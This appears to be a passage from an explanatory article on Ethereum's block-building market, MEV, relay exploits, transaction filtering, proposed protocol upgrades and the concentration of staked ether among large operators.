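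Proof of stake reduces the opportunity to profit by rewriting blocks but doesn't remove it. Attackers who rewrite finalised blocks lose their stake, but the newest blocks aren't yet final. A staker planning a short reorganisation could also wait for a block that contains an unusually valuable trade.

### How validators sell their blocks

Finding profitable trades takes fast software, capital and skill. If every validator had to do it alone, large firms would earn much more than people staking at home. Suppose a firm could extract 0.6 ETH from an average block and a home staker 0.1 ETH. If each validator proposed one block every 170 days, MEV would add 4.0% a year to the firm's return on a 32 ETH validator and 0.7% to the home staker's. Both would also receive about 2.7% in new coins. Home stakers might then let the firm stake their coins for them.

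Proposer-builder separation avoids this by letting proposers sell the right to fill their blocks. Most use MEV-Boost, a program developed by the research company Flashbots. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms*, report that it was behind more than 92.5% of Ethereum's blocks as of December 2025. Here is how a sale might work for the block containing Alice's trade:

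1. Alice's wallet sends her order to the public waiting list or privately to one or more builders.
2. A searcher, meaning a trader who looks for MEV, puts her order between two of its own. The searcher expects to make 0.53 ETH and offers 0.48 ETH to any builder who includes the three trades in that order.
3. A builder combines this bundle with other transactions that pay 0.12 ETH. The block is now worth 0.60 ETH to the builder, who bids 0.57 ETH for the slot.
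4. A relay, an intermediary that both sides trust, checks the block and shows the proposer only its header and the bid.
5. The proposer signs the header with the highest bid and returns it to the relay.
6. The relay reveals the full block and helps to broadcast it. The proposer receives 0.57 ETH and the builder keeps 0.03 ETH.

The proposer has to sign before seeing the transactions because otherwise it could copy the searcher's trades and keep the profit. Once it has signed, the threat of slashing discourages it from switching to another block. A home staker receives the same 0.57 ETH as a large firm would and needs no trading skill. *Decentralization of Ethereum’s Builder Market* (2024) describes this as the purpose of the design, but also calls the builder market one of the least decentralised parts of Ethereum.

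### Why a few builders win

In late August 2026, MEV Watch, a site that tracks builders and relays, counted 6,485 blocks built through MEV-Boost in 24 hours.

| Builder | Share of blocks |
|---|---|
| Titan | 54.1% |
| Quasar | 19.4% |
| BuilderNet | 12.6% |
| Eureka | 7.0% |
| Bombora | 4.6% |
| Others | About 2% |

Titan alone built a majority of these blocks, so their Nakamoto coefficient was 1. The Herfindahl index was about 3,500, nearly twice the level at which US agencies call a market highly concentrated. A builder with a majority can decide what most blocks contain, but it can't reverse payments as a majority of validators could, because it doesn't vote on blocks.

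Private orders are one cause of this concentration. Builders who all see the same public transactions can make roughly the same block, but a searcher's exclusive bundle lets one of them bid more. Zhang and colleagues examined Ethereum's transactions from September 2023 to August 2025 and grouped them into 164,249 order flows, each made up of transactions sent to one program. They measured how far a flow favoured particular builders using

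D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the flow's payments that went to builder i and qᵢ is that builder's share of the whole market. A flow that pays only a builder with half the market scores ln 2, or 0.69. One that pays only a builder with 5% scores ln 20, or 3.0. They then weighted the score by the amount the flow paid, so that a few small trades wouldn't look exclusive by chance.

Only 75 flows counted as exclusive, but they supplied 71% of builders' trading-related revenue. This makes it hard for a new builder to start, because searchers want their trades included quickly and so prefer builders who already win many slots, while a builder needs those searchers' trades to win. A builder that is outbid earns nothing for that slot, even if its bid was only 0.001 ETH too low.

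Users' attempts to protect themselves can strengthen this advantage. If Alice sends her order privately to a trustworthy builder, sandwich bots can't see it, but neither can other builders. Some services share the profits from private orders with users. MEV-Share, for example, returns 90% of eligible MEV by default but doesn't guarantee a payout, according to EconoTimes.

Builders also compete on speed. Prices on ordinary exchanges change constantly, so a builder that can update its bid later has better information about what its trades are worth. Mazorra, Öz and colleagues (2025) report in *The Free Option Problem of ePBS* that trades between those exchanges and Ethereum's pools take up about 2% of block space but contribute about 20% of block value. *The Geography of Block Building*, a post on Flashbots' forum, says that builders separated from relays by an ocean can no longer win without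 exclusive orders. According to *The Block Auction Infrastructure Race*, relays have also sped up bidding by accepting unchecked blocks from builders that post a deposit.

Scale adds to these advantages because a builder can use the same servers and software for every block. The investment firm Greenfield Capital estimates that Titan builds about half of blocks but collects 80% to 85% of what builders keep after paying proposers.

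Zhang and colleagues conclude that separating builders from proposers inevitably leads to concentration, and that exclusive orders speed it up but aren't the root cause. They base this partly on the finding that the largest builders' market shares stopped following their income from exclusive orders after October 2024. But correlations between market share and this income can't establish what causes what. A builder is paid for exclusive orders only in the blocks it wins, so a higher market share would raise that income even if exclusive orders had no effect on who won.

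Later data support the prediction of concentration better than the idea that particular builders are entrenched. In late 2022, no builder had more than 20% of the market. By September 2024, Titan and Beaverbuild together had 87.7%. Beaverbuild's business then moved to BuilderNet, a shared building network, and some of its best order suppliers switched to Titan. By August 2026, Beaverbuild built 0.3% of blocks under its own name, while Quasar and Eureka together built 26%. New builders can evidently enter the market, but a few builders still produce nearly all blocks.

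Relays are less concentrated, though each has considerable power over the auctions it runs. Several relays often deliver the same block, so MEV Watch counts deliveries instead of blocks. In the August data, bloXroute made 36.4% of deliveries through two relays, Ultra Sound made 28.7%, and Titan made 24.1%. Titan is also the largest builder, and as a relay operator it can see competing builders' bids and blocks. *Updated MEV-Boost relay settings*, a BuilderNet announcement on the same forum, acknowledges that running both a builder and a relay can create a conflict of interest.

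### Waiting for a better bid

Proposers are supposed to publish a block at the start of their 12-second slot. But bids keep rising as new transactions arrive and prices move, so a proposer can earn more by waiting, which is called a timing game. *Time is Money* (Schwarz-Schilling et al., 2023) estimated that each extra second of waiting was worth about 0.0065 ETH.

At that rate, a two-second delay earns 0.013 ETH per block. A home staker with one validator would gain about 0.03 ETH a year. An operator with 10% of the stake proposes about 720 blocks a day and would gain about 3,400 ETH a year, enough to pay engineers to find the latest safe moment to publish a block. The percentage gain per block is the same for both, but the home staker is less likely to have connections fast enough to delay safely.

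Waiting is risky because validators vote no later than four seconds into the slot. If the block hasn't reached them, they vote for the previous one, and the next proposer may leave the late block out of the chain. Let V be what a punctual block would earn, g the gain from waiting and r the added risk of losing the block. Waiting pays if

r < g / (V + g)

For a block worth 0.1 ETH and a two-second delay, the proposer can accept an added risk of up to 11.5%.

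Other validators bear some of the cost. A validator that votes for the wrong block because the right one arrived late loses about a quarter of its reward for that vote. The next proposer also loses, because two seconds' worth of new trades went into the late block instead of its own. If every proposer waited two seconds, each auction would again last 12 seconds and nobody would gain from waiting, but validators would have two seconds less to receive and check each block.

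Schwarz-Schilling and colleagues found that few proposers were exploiting this opportunity in 2023. The practice has since become more common, and *The Geography of Block Building* reports that timing games have led relays to open sites in several parts of the world to be closer to proposers.

### The 2023 relay exploit

In April 2023, a validator got a relay to reveal a block's contents and then replaced the block with its own. US prosecutors indicted two brothers over the incident in 2024, alleging that they had used 529.5 ETH to set up 16 validators and sent out trades designed to attract sandwich bots. According to the indictment, the bots' owners bought about $25 million of thinly traded tokens, expecting the brothers' trades to push the prices up.

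One of the brothers' validators was the proposer for that slot. It signed an invalid header and sent it to the relay. Flashbots, which wrote the relay software, said in its incident report that the relay checked the signature but not whether the header was valid. Other nodes rejected the block when the relay tried to publish it, but the relay gave its contents to the proposer anyway. The validator then built another block that kept the bots' purchases but followed them with sales of the same tokens. The bots' money went to the sellers, and the bots were left with nearly worthless tokens.

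This was the validator in Edgington's example, which accepted a slashing penalty of 1 ETH, worth about $1,800. By the indictment's figure, which is higher than Edgington's, the gain was roughly 14,000 times the penalty.

A harsher penalty would not have solved the problem. The validator's entire 32 ETH was worth about $58,000, or 0.2% of the gain. Confiscating the stake of all 16 validators would have taken about $920,000, still less than 4% of the gain. Unlike an attack on finalised history, this theft didn't require a large share of the stake, and one validator can control a block containing trades worth any amount.

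Flashbots changed the software so that relays reveal a block to the proposer only after publishing it successfully. The brothers' lawyers argued that their clients had outwitted predatory traders within the rules of the system. The brothers' trial ended in November 2025 without a verdict because the jury could not agree.

### Payments that builders leave out

In August 2022, the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, banned Americans from dealing with Tornado Cash, a program that hides where coins came from. Several relays began refusing blocks that contained transactions with sanctioned addresses. In November 2022 these relays delivered up to 79% of daily blocks, but by February 2023 their share was below half.

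Those percentages show how many blocks passed through a filter, not how often a filter kept a payment out. Waiting times are better evidence of the filters' effect. *Blockchain Censorship* (Wahrstätter et al., 2023) found that the average wait for Tornado Cash transactions rose 85%, from 15.8 seconds in August 2022 to 29.3 seconds in November. The paper attributed 46% of blocks to participants who intended to comply with the sanctions.

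The two findings fit together. If a share c of blocks excludes a payment at random, the average wait is

12 / (1 − c) seconds

If builders exclude a payment from 46% of blocks, its average wait is 1.85 times as long as usual. Even at 90%, the average wait would be only two minutes. Builders would have to exclude the payment from about 98.5% of blocks to have just a 1% chance of keeping it out for an hour.

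A short delay can still be expensive for someone who needs to add collateral to a loan before the lender's program sells the collateral already posted. Validators could do much more harm than builders by refusing to vote for any block that contained a particular payment. If validators holding most of the stake did this, the payment might never reach the ledger. The filtering after August 2022 did not go that far, and Tornado Cash transactions continued to be included.

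Later, relays that don't filter transactions won much of the market. In November 2024, a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning Tornado Cash programs that nobody could own or alter. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025, but other addresses remain on it.

In the August 2026 data, relays that MEV Watch classifies as filtering made 38.6% of deliveries. They handled a larger share of blocks, at least 56%, because one of them, bloXroute Regulated, delivered 3,641 of the 6,485 blocks. These percentages show how much influence a few companies would have if a government demanded broader filtering. They don't measure how much censorship took place, because most of the blocks would probably have contained no sanctioned transactions anyway.

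### Moving the auction into the protocol

Ethereum's developers plan to make relays unnecessary through EIP-7732, a proposal in the Glamsterdam upgrade. Builders would lock up coins and send signed bids to the proposer, who would commit to one bid in its own part of the block. The protocol would pay the proposer from the winning builder's deposit, even if the builder never delivered its part of the block.

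The builder would then reveal the transactions, and a committee of validators would vote on whether they arrived on time. In the version that Mazorra and colleagues studied, the transactions are due four seconds into the slot, and blobs, which are large packages of data that other networks store on Ethereum, are due at ten seconds. If either is late, the slot has no transactions, but the chain continues. The attack of April 2023 would be much harder, because the builder could wait for votes on the proposer's commitment before revealing anything.

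The main objection is that builders could cancel their blocks after winning. Suppose a builder's block includes a purchase of 1,000 ETH from a pool at $1,550, which the builder plans to resell on an ordinary exchange. If the price falls by 1% before the blob deadline, the purchase loses $15,500. The builder has to pay its bid either way, so it would cancel the block by withholding a blob if the rest of the block was worth less than $15,500. Everyone else's transactions would have to wait for another block.

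Mazorra and colleagues estimated that a builder would have eight seconds to decide, allowing about two seconds for blobs to spread. They looked at about 1.9 million blocks from January 2024 to March 2025 that contained such trades, and found that cancelling would have been profitable in 0.82% of them. The figure approached 6% on the most volatile days, when traders most need their transactions to go through.

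The real numbers could be higher, because builders would make riskier trades if they could cancel them. The paper's simplest model assumes that price changes follow a bell curve and that the block contains nothing else of value. The best purchase is then 0.61σL, where σ is the typical price change during the window and L is the pool's reserve. This purchase makes money only if the price rises by more than 0.61σ, so the builder would cancel 73% of the time. Builders lose more by cancelling a block that contains other valuable transactions. In the historical data, cancelling would have been worthwhile for 0.66% of Titan's blocks but 23% of those from one tiny builder that relied heavily on trades with outside exchanges.

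Cutting the window from eight seconds to two would reduce profitable cancellations by more than 77%, but would give up some of the extra time to spread blobs, which is one of the upgrade's main benefits. A penalty of 0.075 ETH for each cancelled block would reduce profitable cancellations by about 75%. But builders would need more capital, making it harder to enter the market, and some would pay penalties for accidental delays. Mazorra and colleagues also tested a penalty that rises after each cancellation and falls otherwise, which kept cancellations to about 0.1% of blocks with an average penalty of 0.104 ETH. Three of the four researchers work for Flashbots, which runs a relay that EIP-7732 could make unnecessary, but others can check their data and model independently.

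Brooks (2026), in *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Test Puts Builder Trust Under Pressure*, warned that a builder that withheld blocks could return under a new name, so proposers might find it hard to use reputation to avoid unreliable builders. The proposal would also do little about concentration. Builders with exclusive orders and fast connections could still bid the most, and proposers might keep using relays if relays offered them better bids.

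*Ethereum Core Devs Drop FOCIL from Hegotá Fork* (Basis Desk, 2026) gave 26 January 2027 as the tentative date for activating Glamsterdam on the main network, subject to a test on 15 December. *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade May Slip Into 2027* (Smith, 2026) attributed the delay to a different part of the upgrade, which changes the price of computation and could disrupt thousands of existing programs.

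### Forcing transactions into blocks

EIP-7732 would still let builders exclude anyone's transactions. A second proposal, EIP-7805 (FOCIL), would restrict this. In each slot, 16 randomly chosen validators would publish short lists of pending transactions they had seen. The builder would have to include every valid transaction on the lists unless the block was full, and other validators would refuse to vote for a block that broke this rule.

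Any one of the 16 validators could get Alice's payment onto a list. If 80% of validators refused to list it, the chance that all 16 would leave it out would be 0.8¹⁶, or 2.8%. Under the present system, a builder with most of the market can exclude the payment from most blocks on its own.

Even if the proposal works as intended, it wouldn't prevent sandwich trades, because it controls whether a transaction gets into a block but not its position there. It also can't help with orders that users send privately, because the validators making the lists wouldn't see them. Some validators worry about legal trouble if the rules require them to vote for blocks containing sanctioned payments. Supporters reply that a validator following a compulsory rule is easier to defend than one that chose the payment itself, but this may not persuade every regulator.

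Developers had planned FOCIL as a main feature of Hegotá, the upgrade after Glamsterdam. In November 2026, the group Ethlabs proposed reconsidering it to free up time for defences against quantum computers, according to Basis Desk's *Ethlabs Proposes Ethereum Post-Quantum Pivot for 2027* (2026). On 3 December, developers agreed to drop it from Hegotá, but they still had to ratify the decision at a meeting the following week. Basis Desk reports that FOCIL's champions, Thomas Thiery and Jihoon Song, led the withdrawal, which all six teams writing Ethereum's transaction-processing software supported. Ben Adams, a developer on one of those teams, considered the design too complex, and a contributor to another team said it wasn't ready.

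Hegotá will instead focus on letting accounts use signatures that quantum computers can't forge. Until developers add FOCIL in a later upgrade, Ethereum will have no rule requiring builders to include valid payments.

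## Why stake gathers with a few operators

A few organisations hold about half of Ethereum's stake, mainly because customers and investors brought it to them. Critics of proof of stake often say that it makes the rich richer because rewards compound, but compounding doesn't change anyone's share if everyone earns the same percentage and reinvests it. If Alice stakes 32 ETH, an exchange stakes 3.2 million, and both reinvest all they earn, the exchange will always have 100,000 times as much as Alice.

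### Compounding and luck

Compounding does hurt people who don't stake. At the end of September 2026, validators held 43.8 million ETH, or 35.9% of the supply, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026), which summarises a report by the investment firm Bitwise. They earned 2.63% a year, of which 2.53 percentage points came from new coins. These coins add about 0.9% a year to the supply. Leaving aside the fees that the protocol destroys, a holder who doesn't stake therefore loses about 0.9% of her share of all ether each year, while a staker who reinvests gains about 1.7%. This gain would vanish if everyone staked. *The Shape of Issuance Curves to Come*, a post on Ethereum's research forum, compares that situation to a stock split, in which everyone has more units but the same share of the whole.

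On Solana, stakers held 69% of the supply in September and earned 5.99%. If nearly all of that came from new coins, a non-staker's share of the supply shrank by about 4% a year, while a staker's grew by about 1.8%. That gain was almost the same as on Ethereum, though Solana's advertised yield was more than twice as high. Other networks have staked shares between those of Ethereum and Solana. *The Bitwise Staking Report, Q3 2026* (Benbrik and Klich, 2026) put the share in July at 45% on Near and 41% on Avalanche.

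Ethereum also destroys part of every fee, which moves wealth from people who spend ether to people who save it. McIntyre objects to this in *Proof of Stake Is Broken Because of its Incentives*, published on the website of Ethereum Classic, which kept proof of work. But all savers gain in proportion to their coins, staked or not, so destroying fees doesn't increase large stakers' holdings relative to those of small stakers.

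Stakers receive equal returns only on average, since a lottery decides who gets some of the rewards. Suppose ten people hold one coin each, and the protocol gives a new coin to one of them at random. Each person has a 10% chance of rising from 1/10 of the coins to 2/11, and a 90% chance of falling to 1/11, so their expected share is still exactly 1/10. *Evolution of Shares in a Proof-of-Stake Cryptocurrency* (Roşu and Saleh, 2020) proved that this holds for any number of holders, however many coins each has. A rich holder is more likely to win each coin but loses a larger share of the total whenever someone else wins.

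Fanti, Kogan and colleagues (2018), in *Compounding of Wealth in Proof-of-Stake Cryptocurrencies*, derived the same average, yet they warned of a "rich-get-richer effect". They were concerned about how far shares spread out by chance. Early winners have better odds in later draws, so a run of luck at the start can have permanent effects. If π is Alice's starting share and N is the initial number of coins divided by a constant block reward, Roşu and Saleh's formula for the variance of her eventual share is

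π(1 − π) / (N + 1)

As the number of blocks grows, Fanti and colleagues' formula gives the same result, so the two papers agree on the mathematics and differ mainly in their examples. Fanti and colleagues imagined a proof-of-stake Bitcoin that began with 50 coins and paid 50 per block, so N is 1. Someone who began with a third of the coins would typically end up 33 percentage points above or below that share. On Ethereum today, 43.8 million ETH is staked and each block's proposer receives about 0.05 ETH of new coins, so N is about 876 million. Under the same formula, a staker with 10% would typically see their share drift by only 0.001 percentage points.

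Roşu and Saleh add that poorer holders have more stable shares, which is true in percentage points. Relative to their own holdings, however, someone with 1% of the coins faces 3.3 times as much variation as someone with 10%. Fanti and colleagues showed that small stakers can reduce this variation by pooling, which is one reason to join a large service. This reason is weak for a validator with 32 ETH on Ethereum, because the proposer lottery would move its eventual share by about 4% of its starting value.

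The papers also recommend different reward schedules. Fanti and colleagues proved that the fairest way to hand out a fixed number of coins over a fixed period is to make each reward the same fraction of the existing stake. In their Bitcoin example, this cuts the typical drift over 1,000 blocks from 33 points to about 11. Roşu and Saleh showed that if such rewards continue forever, the variance keeps growing until each holder has either everything or nothing. Shares remain stable if rewards grow more slowly than the stake, as they do in Ethereum, where total rewards grow with the square root of the stake.

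Both results assume that stakers follow the rules. In simulations by Fanti and colleagues, compounding made block-withholding attacks more effective than under proof of work, because an attacker could stake the extra rewards. Changing the reward schedule did not help.

### Why size pays a little

Running a validator has fixed costs, which do favour large stakers. At $2,070 per ether, the price on 10 November, a home validator such as Alice earned about $1,740 a year on 32 ETH. If her computer, electricity and internet connection cost $400 a year, she would keep 2.0% of her stake annually instead of 2.6%. A company with a thousand times her stake would spend a far smaller fraction of its income on equipment. After ten years of reinvesting, its coins would have grown about 6% more than hers.

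Until May 2025, Ethereum also made compounding harder for small stakers. A validator earned nothing on any balance above 32 ETH, so Alice would have needed another 32 ETH to start a second validator before she could earn a return on her rewards. At today's yield, earning that much would take her 38 years, while a company with 38 validators could start another one every year. The Pectra upgrade removed most of this disadvantage by letting one validator earn rewards on up to 2,048 ETH.

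The penalties for going offline are small. A home validator that is offline for a week loses about 0.03 ETH, or $54, including the income it would have earned. McIntyre argues that these penalties drive people to large services, though fear of them may do so more than the actual losses. Skill at extracting MEV also matters little at present, because fees and MEV together supplied only 0.10 percentage points of the 2.63% yield, and home stakers can sell their blocks to the same builders as everyone else.

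Differences in mining costs, such as the price of electricity, matter much more. Roşu and Saleh cite models in which these differences lead to extreme concentration, and point out that all buyers of a coin pay the same market price. McIntyre reaches the opposite conclusion and compares staking to banking, where large firms can add customers at almost no cost. Miners grow more slowly because they have to find power and buildings.

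A large staker earns only a slightly higher yield than a small one, but little apart from the entry queue prevents it from growing quickly. Reinvesting rewards at a 2.63% yield would take more than 25 years to double a holding, but Bitmine, a company that raises money from investors to buy ether, increased its share of all staked ether from about 1.4% to 11.5% in the first half of 2026.

### Why people hand over their coins

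Most people with ether can't run a validator alone, since it requires 32 ETH, which costs about $66,000. Many already keep their coins at an exchange, where staking takes one click. Funds and companies often prefer, or are required, to have a custodian hold their keys. Lido's *GOOSE-2026 & EGGs-2026 H1 Report* (2026) shows institutional staking rising from 25.9% of the total to 35.3% in six months.

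Liquid staking gives customers a token they can sell at any time or use as collateral for a loan, while their ether remains staked. A customer who deposits 1 ETH with Lido, the largest such service, receives 1 stETH, which represents the deposit and its rewards. Lido takes 10% of the rewards.

Ethereum's queues to start and stop staking make these tokens more attractive. In early October 2026, about 800,000 ETH was waiting to exit (Daodu, 2026, *Tom Lee's BitMine Owns 4.9% of All Ethereum*). At the limit of 57,600 ETH a day, someone joining that queue would wait about two weeks, whereas a token holder could sell in seconds, perhaps at a discount. The queue to start staking exceeded 70 days earlier in the year, according to Lido. A new validator would have missed rewards worth about 0.5% of its stake during that wait, while someone who bought existing stETH on the market would have earned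 rewards immediately.

The most popular staking token tends to be the most useful. More traders are ready to buy it, so a large holder can sell without moving the price much, and more lenders accept it as collateral. A new service might offer the same yield, but its token would be harder to sell, and home stakers have no token to sell. This advantage keeps growing with the size of the service, unlike the advantage of spreading the cost of a computer over more stake.

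### Ethereum's largest stakers

Lido's report ranks the largest stakers on 30 June 2026, including coins in the entry queue. The approximate shares at the start of the year follow from the changes it lists.

| Staker | Share of all staked ether, start of 2026 | Share, 30 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lido | 23.9% | 21.2% |
| Bitmine | 1.4% | 11.5% |
| Coinbase | 11.5% | 10.9% |
| Binance | 9.1% | 7.9% |
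| Ether.fi | 5.9% | 4.1% |
| Figment | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| Kraken | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Grayscale, through Coinbase | 3.2% | 3.1% |

The three largest operators together held more than a third of the stake, enough to halt finality, and the four largest held more than half. The Nakamoto coefficient was therefore 3 or 4, depending on the threshold. Lido alone came close to a third in 2023, but its share has since fallen. In 2026 its deposits grew by 386,000 ETH in six months, to 9.13 million, but its share still fell because the total stake grew faster.

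Daodu reports that by 5 October, Bitmine owned 6,016,414 ETH and had staked 5,067,309 of it. It owned 4.9% of all ether but held 11.6% of the stake, because most other ether isn't staked. If Bitmine reached its goal of owning 5% of the supply and staked everything, it would have about 13.6% of the votes at the current level of staking. Withdrawing its present stake would take about three months, even if nobody else were in the queue.

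The coefficient depends on whether Lido counts as one staker, because Lido distributes its customers' coins among about 700 operators. In Sandmark's *Lido's Shrinking Share Is a Win, Node Chief Argues* (2026), Will Shannon, who manages Lido's relations with its operators, said 34 professional companies manage about 88% of the coins. Lido splits this stake evenly among them, so each company controls about 236,000 ETH, or 0.55% of all stake. Anyone who posts a deposit can join a separate programme, in which about 430 operators manage 750,000 ETH.

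Lido's operators can refuse to take part in an attack, and no single operator could do much damage. But holders of Lido's voting token, LDO, choose the operators, set the fees and can change the software that holds customers' coins. A bug in that software or a bad decision by LDO holders could affect all 9.13 million ETH. If each Lido operator counts separately and Grayscale's coins count as Coinbase's, Coinbase, Bitmine and Binance together held 33.4% of the stake in June, again just over a third. The table combines coins that companies stake themselves with coins they have others stake, so it may overstate how many validators Bitmine runs.

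Shannon considers the exchanges a greater danger than Lido. Sandmark puts the combined share of Coinbase, Kraken and Binance at about 30% of the stake. Lido's own table, compiled ten days later, puts it at 22.2%, or 25.3% with Grayscale. Shannon has an obvious interest in the comparison with Lido, but he is right that an order from one company's management, or from a government to that company, could change how all of its validators behave.

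### Votes with other people's money

An operator that stakes its own coins loses them if it attacks the ledger, but most large operators stake mainly customers' coins. Economists call this an agency problem, because the operator chooses the software, casts the votes and decides which blocks to propose, while its customers bear most of the loss if something goes wrong.

Suppose an operator runs validators with $1 billion of Lido's ether. At a 2.63% yield, the validators earn $26.3 million a year. About 6.15% of that goes to Lido's treasury and 3.85%, or about $1 million, goes to the operator. If the operator helped to finalise two conflicting histories and the protocol confiscated the entire stake, customers would lose $1 billion. The operator would lose a business earning $1 million a year, any deposit it had posted, and probably its reputation. A briber might therefore have to offer it tens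 of millions of dollars instead of a billion. A court could add to the operator's losses, since Lido's main operators are known companies.

Customers have little reason to watch any one operator. If one of the 34 companies made a mistake that got all of its validators slashed, and no others, the penalties would total roughly 4,300 ETH. Lido would spread the loss over all holders of its token, so each would lose about 0.05%. Few people would research 34 companies to avoid such a small loss. Lido warns customers that some groups of operators post deposits, while only selection and reputation keep others honest. Its July 2026 upgrade introduced deposits for the professional companies too.

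Customers can also dismiss an operator. Whoever controls the address that receives a validator's withdrawals can now make the validator exit without the operator's cooperation, as the Ethereum Foundation (2026) notes about its own validators. This protects the coins if an operator disappears or demands a ransom. It is too slow to stop an attack, because the validator keeps voting every 6.4 minutes while it waits in the exit queue.

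pintail, de Tychey and colleagues (2026), in *EIP-8363*, a proposal to change Ethereum's rewards, worry that the largest operators will come to seem too big to fail. If a single accident threatened the savings of millions of people, those people would press developers to reverse it. Ethereum has a precedent, since in 2016 its community rewrote the ledger's balances to undo the theft of coins from an investment fund called The DAO. Customers who expect a rescue have no reason to demand a higher yield from a riskier operator, so they choose the largest, which makes a rescue still more likely. Nobody has tested this on Ethereum, because no large operator has suffered a serious slashing.

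### How exchanges took over Steem

In 2020, three exchanges used customers' coins to change who controlled Steem, the blockchain that supported the social media site Steemit. Steem let coin holders elect 20 main block producers, known as witnesses. Each holder could vote for up to 30 candidates, and their full stake counted for each one. The group of voters with the most stake could therefore win every seat.

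The company behind Steemit owned about a fifth of all STEEM coins and had promised not to vote with them. In February 2020, Justin Sun, the founder of the rival blockchain Tron, bought the company. The witnesses feared he would break the promise, so they changed the software to freeze the company's coins. On 2 March, the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex locked up large amounts of their customers' STEEM and voted for witnesses who supported Sun. His side won all 20 witness seats and lifted the freeze.

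Binance's chief executive said he had thought he was approving a routine upgrade. Binance and Huobi withdrew their votes within days after a public outcry. But Steem released locked coins only in instalments over 13 weeks, so the exchanges couldn't immediately get back all the coins they owed their customers. On 20 March, Sun's opponents copied the ledger to a new blockchain, Hive, and left out the company's coins. In May, Steem's new witnesses confiscated about 23.6 million STEEM, worth roughly $5 million, from 64 accounts, including those of prominent opponents.

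Both sides disregarded property rights when they were inconvenient, and the customers whose coins decided the election had no say in it. Exchanges could not repeat this as quickly on Ethereum, where at most 57,600 ETH can start voting each day. At that rate, a newcomer would need more than a year to reach a third of the stake. Ethereum's validators also can't change its rules by voting, because each user's node rejects blocks that break its existing rules. But the exchanges in the table wouldn't need to stake anything new, because they could change how their existing validators vote without asking their customers.

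### The same bug in many validators

Hundreds of independent operators can still fail together if they use the same software. Every Ethereum validator needs a consensus client, a program that follows the chain and decides how to vote. Five are in common use. Data Always (2025), in *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot*, identified which clients proposers used from their requests to a relay run by Flashbots. In one week of December 2025, proposers using only the Lighthouse client accounted for 39% of all slots, or 45% of those in which the relay received a request. Lighthouse's share had risen from 26% in January, while the share of proposers using only Prysm had fallen from 28% to 15%.

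On 4 December 2025, the day after an Ethereum upgrade called Fusaka, Prysm failed. Votes from nodes that had fallen behind caused it to rebuild old versions of the ledger repeatedly, leaving the computers running it able to do little else. Over about four and a half hours, proposers missed 248 of 1,344 blocks, and the share of validators voting fell to about 75% at times. Finality continued because more than two thirds were still voting. Validators lost about 382 ETH in rewards before operators applied a workaround.

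The same fault in Lighthouse would probably have stopped finality and started the inactivity leak. A fault that made validators vote for an invalid chain, as happened on the Holešky test network, would be worse.

Operators still have practical reasons to use popular software. It has more guides and more people who can help when something breaks. Switching also risks slashing if the old and new programs run the same keys at once. If the popular program earns 0.5% more in rewards than its rivals, a validator with 32 ETH gains about 0.004 ETH a year by using it. A week offline during an inactivity leak would lose the validator about 2.2 ETH. An owner should therefore give up the extra income if she thinks the chance of such a failure is more than about 1 in 500 a year. An operator that stakes other people's coins bears little of that loss, but its customers can see its yield every day.

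Ethereum's penalties for joint failure also take effect too abruptly to guide this choice. The correlation penalty applies only to slashable votes, and the leak begins only when more than a third of the stake stops voting, so software with 30% of the stake could fail without triggering either. If Prysm's users had a fifth of the stake, they lost less than 0.002 ETH per 32 ETH in the December failure. As one would expect after such a small loss, Data Always saw no meaningful rise in the use of Lighthouse, the most popular program, in the following two weeks. The usage figures cover only proposers who use one relay, and some operators run several programs at once.

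### Limits that operators set for themselves

A service could stop accepting deposits once it reached a certain size. Lido's voters overwhelmingly rejected such a limit in 2022, while several smaller competitors later promised to stay below 22% of the stake. A limit would reduce a large service's income but costs nothing to a service that is far from reaching it. Bitmine's 5% target is a goal for how much to buy, and its managers can change it.

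A limit on a service's total stake may also push stake towards more concentrated operators. If Lido had refused deposits in 2026, some of its customers would probably have gone to exchanges, which run most of their validators in-house. Limits on individual operators within a service seem more useful, and Lido aims to keep each of its operators below 1% of all Ethereum stake. But Lido also limits the stake in its programme that is open to anyone, and this limit works against decentralisation. Lido's *Staking Modules Updates* (2026) reports an increase in that limit from 8.5% to 9% of Lido's own stake, or about 2% of Ethereum's.

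Large services can pay for a diversity of software and locations that individual stakers wouldn't pay for. In 2026 Lido began to reward professional operators for using less common software and locations. By the middle of the year, its two most widely used programs for processing transactions each ran on about a third of those operators' validators, the lowest concentration since Lido began. Some of its operators are teams that write Ethereum software, and Lido had paid seven of these teams 8,710 stETH, or about $21 million, by July (Lido, 2026). These figures, which come from Lido's own publications, suggest that some of the harm from concentration depends on how a large service behaves. Lido's voters could end these policies at any time.

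### Fewer but larger validators

The 2025 upgrade that raised the maximum balance per validator to 2,048 ETH reduced the number of validators from nearly 1.1 million to about 881,000, even as the stake reached a record. Nodes have fewer votes to process, and operators have fewer keys to protect. The Ethereum Foundation expects to need about 35 keys for a stake that would have taken more than 2,000 under the old limit. It uses less popular software and spreads its equipment over several countries. It also builds its own blocks, which most stakers avoid because it usually earns less.

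Larger validators don't change who controls the stake, because one validator with 2,048 ETH has the same voting weight as 64 validators with 32 ETH each. Larger validators mainly help small stakers compound their rewards, and make the number of validators an even poorer measure of decentralisation.

### Paying less for stake

EIP-8363, a draft published in July 2026, would discourage staking by destroying a growing part of validators' rewards. If D is the amount of ether staked, the protocol would destroy this fraction of the rewards from new coins:

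(D / 60.25 million)^(3/2)

The fraction reaches 100% when stakers hold about half of the supply. The table compares the yield from new coins under the two sets of rules, scaled from the 2.53% that validators earned in the third quarter.

| Ether staked | Share of supply | Current rules | EIP-8363, after its transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 25% | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| 43.8 million | 36% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
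| 50 million | 41% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| 60.25 million | 49% | 2.2% | 0% |
| All of it | 100% | 1.5% | 0% |

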